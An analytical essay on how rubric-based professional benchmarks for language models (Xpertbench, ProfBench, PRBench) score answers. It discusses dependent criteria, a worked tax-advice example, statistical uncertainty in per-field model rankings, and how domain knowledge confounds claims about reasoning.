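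Models that score higher on legal accuracy usually score higher on reasoning too. Among the 14 models with overall scores above 50%, the correlation is 0.83, or 0.93 if GPT-5.2 is excluded. This could be because models that know more law also reason better. But the criteria also depend on each other. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on rubrics, points out that adding up weights treats each criterion as independent, when meeting one often requires meeting another.

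### Two answers with the same total

The house-sale item from the first section shows how this dependence affects a score. Suppose a client asks for written advice on the sale and a tax adviser writes this rubric.

| Criterion | Category | Points | Answer X | Answer Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States that a single seller can exclude up to $250,000 | Fact | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| States that the seller must have owned and lived in the home for two of the last five years | Fact | 3 | 3 | 3 |
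| Finds that she lived there for 27 months of the five-year period | Application | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Concludes that $50,000 is taxable | Application | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Puts the conclusion first, in plain language | Presentation | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | | 20 | 10 | 10 |

Answer X states the law correctly but makes the counting mistake from the first section, so it concludes that the whole $300,000 profit is taxable. Answer Y has the right number of months but gives the limit as $500,000, so it concludes that none of the profit is taxable. Both score 50%, but both would give the client the wrong tax bill.

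By category, X gets 8 out of 8 for facts and 0 out of 10 for application, while Y gets 3 out of 8 for facts and 5 out of 10 for application. But Y's reasoning was sound throughout, and it lost the other 5 application points only because it started with the wrong limit.

School examiners often deal with this by giving credit for later steps that follow correctly from an earlier mistake. The adviser could split the conclusion into two criteria, one for whether the amount is correct and one for whether it follows from the rule and dates stated in the answer. Y would then get full marks for reasoning and lose points only for knowledge. None of the benchmarks behind the category scores above systematically marks this way.

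### Do different fields have different leaders?

*Xpertbench* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 came first in law and the humanities, while GPT-5.4 came first in finance. It concludes that no single model is best for all expert work. These different rankings would be hard to explain if one general reasoning ability decided the scores in every field.

However, the results come from a subset of 245 tasks. The paper doesn't report how many were in each field, but if the subset has the same mix of fields as the full benchmark, about 39 were in law and 21 in the humanities. The last column of the table assumes that the gap between two models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 20 points.

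| Field | Tasks in subset, estimated | Leader | Runner-up | Gap (points) | Standard error of gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 44 | GPT-5.4, 84.7% | Doubao 2.0 Pro, 73.8% | 10.8 | 3.0 |
| Law | 39 | Claude Opus 4.6, 65.5% | Doubao 2.0 Pro, 65.1% | 0.5 | 3.2 |
| Education | 60 | GPT-5.4, 59.3% | GPT-5.2, 58.4% | 0.9 | 2.6 |
| Engineering and applied sciences | 50 | Claude Opus 4.6, 49.6% | GPT-5, 48.2% | 1.4 | 2.8 |
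| Humanities and social sciences | 21 | Claude Opus 4.6, 83.0% | GPT-5.4, 80.6% | 2.4 | 4.4 |

Only GPT-5.4's lead in finance is clearly larger than chance would explain, and it would still be about two standard errors if the standard deviation were 35 points. Claude's lead in law is so small that confirming it would take roughly 7,000 law tasks, and the full benchmark has 215. The finance result is therefore good evidence that the models' strengths differ, but Claude's leads in law and the humanities add almost nothing to that evidence.

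Claude's first place overall is also uncertain. It leads GPT-5.4 by 66.2% to 64.8% on all 245 tasks, but GPT-5.4 has the higher unweighted average across the five fields in the table, 66.4% to 65.9%. GPT-5.4 is also slightly ahead when the five fields are weighted by their estimated number of tasks. Claude's overall lead probably comes from computer science and healthcare, which the paper doesn't report separately because their samples were too small.

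Even the finance lead doesn't show that GPT-5.4 reasons better about finance. In the Lockheed task, 74 of the 105 points are for correct names and figures, and the leading models could search for information. A model that is good at finding the right line in an annual report could win by a wide margin on tasks like this.

Developers' training priorities probably matter too. On ProfBench, the best closed models led the best open ones by less than 1 point in physics but by 15 in finance. Wang and colleagues suggest that the developers of open models may have concentrated on mathematics and programming, which are closer to physics than to finance. Each field has only 20 tasks, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

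Style may explain some surprising results on PRBench's law leaderboard. Scale Labs lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 43.1%, below the much older GPT-5 at 49.0%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 also scores 49.0%, almost 10 points below Fable 5.1, although the two ran at different reasoning settings. GPT-6.2 has a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, so a general decline in reasoning is unlikely to explain its law score. GPT-6.2 may write shorter answers that leave out some of the extra points PRBench rewards, or answer in a style to which o4-mini gives low marks.

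Answer length can affect rubric scores. When Wang and colleagues raised GPT-5's verbosity setting from low to high, its average answer nearly doubled in length and its ProfBench score rose from 62.2% to 66.3%. A difference of 4.1 points is too small to explain the finance lead on *Xpertbench*, but large enough to change the order of several of the other fields.

### Is it a problem to mix knowledge and reasoning?

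A benchmark used to choose a model for professional work should measure a mixture of reasoning and domain knowledge. A client who follows bad tax advice pays the penalty whether the adviser forgot the law or miscounted the months. Experts weight each criterion by how much it matters to a good answer, and removing the knowledge criteria would make the score a worse guide to whether the advice is safe to use. A firm should still check whether the benchmark resembles its own work. If the firm will give the model the relevant documents, ProfBench's results with documents are more useful than its results without them.

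The same mixture is a confound for a claim about general reasoning, because a difference in knowledge can look like a difference in reasoning. Akyürek and colleagues say they designed the questions in PRBench (Professional Reasoning Bench) to be solvable through reasoning alone, without tools such as web search. But the questions cover the laws of many countries, which a model without search has to remember.

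In one task, police in New Hampshire arrest a man for recording an officer who is searching his house without a warrant, and his lawyer asks how to defend him. One criterion gives 10 points, the maximum, for citing *Glik v. Cunniffe*, a federal appeals court decision on recording the police. A model can reach an argument about free speech by reasoning, but it has to know the case already to cite it.

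Web access made little difference on the hardest law tasks. Search raised o3's score from 35.2% to 39.8% and GPT-5's from 37.7% to 38.3%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 29.7% to 25.5%. Supporters of the reasoning label could take this as evidence that missing facts weren't the main problem, but the test also measured how well the models used search. Akyürek and colleagues found that some models relied too heavily on search results and didn't write a coherent answer. *Xpertbench* likewise reports that browsing can distract models from the analysis.

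An open-book version could supply the relevant statutes and cases, mixed in with others, and award points only for choosing and applying the right ones. In the New Hampshire task, the model would still have to argue that an officer on duty in a client's driveway can't reasonably expect privacy and that the court should therefore dismiss the charge.
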